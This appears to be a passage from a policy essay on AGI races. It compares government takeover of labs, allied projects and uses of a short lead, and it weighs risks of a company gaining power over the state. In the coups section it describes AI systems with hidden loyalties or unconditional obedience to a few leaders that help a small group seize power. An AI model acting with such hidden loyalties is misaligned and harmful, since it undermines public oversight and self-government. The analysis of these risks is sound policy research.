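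The comparison fails if the AGI can do the secret steps itself. A foreign army with electricity still has to design a bomber, whereas a stolen AGI might design one for it. Governments would then have a strong reason to guard the general system, and they could physically control the large computing clusters needed to train it. So the disagreement is largely about how much military work remains after a country has the model.

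Officials are most likely to take over the leading laboratory after a frightening demonstration, but by then several others may be close to the same result. The takeover would give the government one copy of the technology without stopping the other laboratories. To get a monopoly, the government would have to act earlier, when the case for spending trillions would be weaker.

A government takeover of the laboratory could also reduce what the country gained. In the RAND model, a lead that lasts without self-improvement depends on wide use, because use improves the technology and brings in the money to pay for hardware. Classifying the system would weaken both effects. Researchers might also leave.

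The government has cheaper ways to get what it needs. In 2020 it promised to buy large quantities of Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and the companies kept ownership of them. The government could use a similar contract for AGI to pay for security and guarantee itself early access. This would work as long as the company agreed to the government's terms, but Anthropic did not agree to them in February 2026.

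### Proposals for a centralized or allied project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at every stage. The government might not need to own the laboratories if it used the Defense Production Act to claim most of the available computing power, because nobody else could then train a comparable model. The legality of doing so is disputed.

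Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a national project to build AGI first could succeed. They argue that it would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep the AI under control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance of going well, the chance of all seven going well would be only 21 percent. The chances are surely not independent, so this figure only illustrates how hard it would be to meet all seven conditions.

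Barnett and Scher think a national project would carry less risk of criminals or terrorists misusing AI than today's lightly regulated companies do, but more risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule. Their comparison is useful, even though they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI, and they rate nearly every alternative as very dangerous.

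In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. In that program, allied countries share the cost and get different levels of access depending on their contributions. Allies already hold much of what the United States would need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity.

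Belfield ranks the three kinds of project on seven properties.

| Project | First on | Second on | Last on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| One government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse |
| Allied partnership | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Security | Feasibility |

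With 1 point for each first place, 2 for each second and 3 for each last, the private and national projects tie at 16 points, and the allied project does best with 10. The rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the allied project ranks last on feasibility. The F-35 itself is notorious for delays and overspending. An allied project would also change what winning meant, because Washington would have to share decisions and benefits with the other members. In exchange, Washington might get a longer lead, since allies could otherwise withhold supplies or start their own project.

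### What to do with a short lead

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race what America would do next if it reached AGI one or at most two years before China. China would know that AGI was possible and would hurry to build its own. Branwen lists possible answers, from sharing the system with China to attacking Chinese projects, and also asks who the "you" in these plans is. If the winner is a private company, the choice among these options depends a great deal on who makes it.

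| Use of the lead | The company | The government |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access | Can do it | Can tax or block the sales |
| Build a better system | Can do it | Needs the company's help |
| License the system to a rival country | Can do it if export law allows | Can permit or forbid it |
| Agree on limits with rival countries | Can only limit itself | Can negotiate a treaty |
| Attack rival projects | Has no lawful right to | Could do it, at the risk of war |

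The company would naturally sell the system or improve it. Either would make the company richer, but only rapid self-improvement by the system would be likely to keep China from catching up. The government has options that could stop a rival, but they are dangerous or need the rival's consent. A president who wanted to use the lead aggressively might also need the company's staff to run the system, and they could refuse.

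The peaceful default would be to enjoy the growth. If the $30 trillion American economy grew at a yearly rate of 10 percent instead of 2 for seven months, it would end up about $1.4 trillion larger. That gain is less than 5 percent of the economy and far smaller than the gaps in Sytsma's simulations.

Defense may be a better use of the time. An AGI could find and repair flaws in hospitals' and power companies' software, and the repairs would remain after China had its own system. Aschenbrenner also suggests spending part of a lead on safety research. A company could begin both by itself, though the government would have to help with military systems. Neither would give America lasting supremacy, so people who race for it still have to answer Branwen.

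Hastings-Woodhouse would require a government project to plan from the beginning how to use its advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. This may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. A company that reached AGI privately would have no duty to make such a plan, and the government might not have time to make one.

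### The risk of a company gaining power over its government

A company's lead could also give it power over the state. Aschenbrenner thinks it "quite plausible" that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did much of those people's work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

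The paper focuses mainly on AI systems that obey a few leaders unconditionally, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Its remedies include rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for more than one institution. Some of these would be useful even if a coup were very unlikely, because they would also expose ordinary abuses.

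Today's laboratories are far from having this kind of power. They depend on public electricity grids, courts and police, and on employees who could object. A seven-month lead in models would not remove that dependence unless AI had already taken over much of the state's work or could improve very quickly. It is easier to imagine a milder problem, in which a government that relies on one company's AGI for its defense hesitates to regulate, tax or prosecute that company.

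Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason for the government to take over. But a national project would put the same system in the hands of a president and a few officials, who could also abuse it. Belfield ranks the national project worst on misuse for that reason, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for dealing with power grabs from inside the project. Having several companies with similar models would guard against abuse by either a chief executive or a president, though by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' reasoning the companies would also race harder.

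If a company's leaders did gain power over the government, the country would have produced the first AGI but lost the ability to govern itself. It would be strange to call that a national victory, even if the country's residents became richer.

### What each scenario assumes

| Scenario | Length of lead | Who holds the model | Can the state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two economies compete | 3 to 24 months at first, then growing or fading | The leading economy as a whole | Not modeled |
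| Companies race each other | Not specified | The winning company | Not by default, though policy changes incentives |
| The government takes over | Months could be decisive | A government-led project, perhaps run by contractors | Yes |
| Allies build it together | Long enough to be clearly ahead | Governments and companies jointly | Yes, if the members agree |
| A short lead with no plan | One year, two at most | Unclear | Unclear |
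| A company gains power over the state | Long enough to act before anyone can respond | A few company leaders | No |

It is hard for a state to have both a long lead and control over it, because a long lead gives the company more bargaining power, while a short one leaves the government little time to build a project. The government's best chance is to settle access, security and authority before any company reaches AGI. Aschenbrenner expects officials to do roughly this once the danger is obvious, but his forecast depends on their recognizing the danger before the first AGI is finished.
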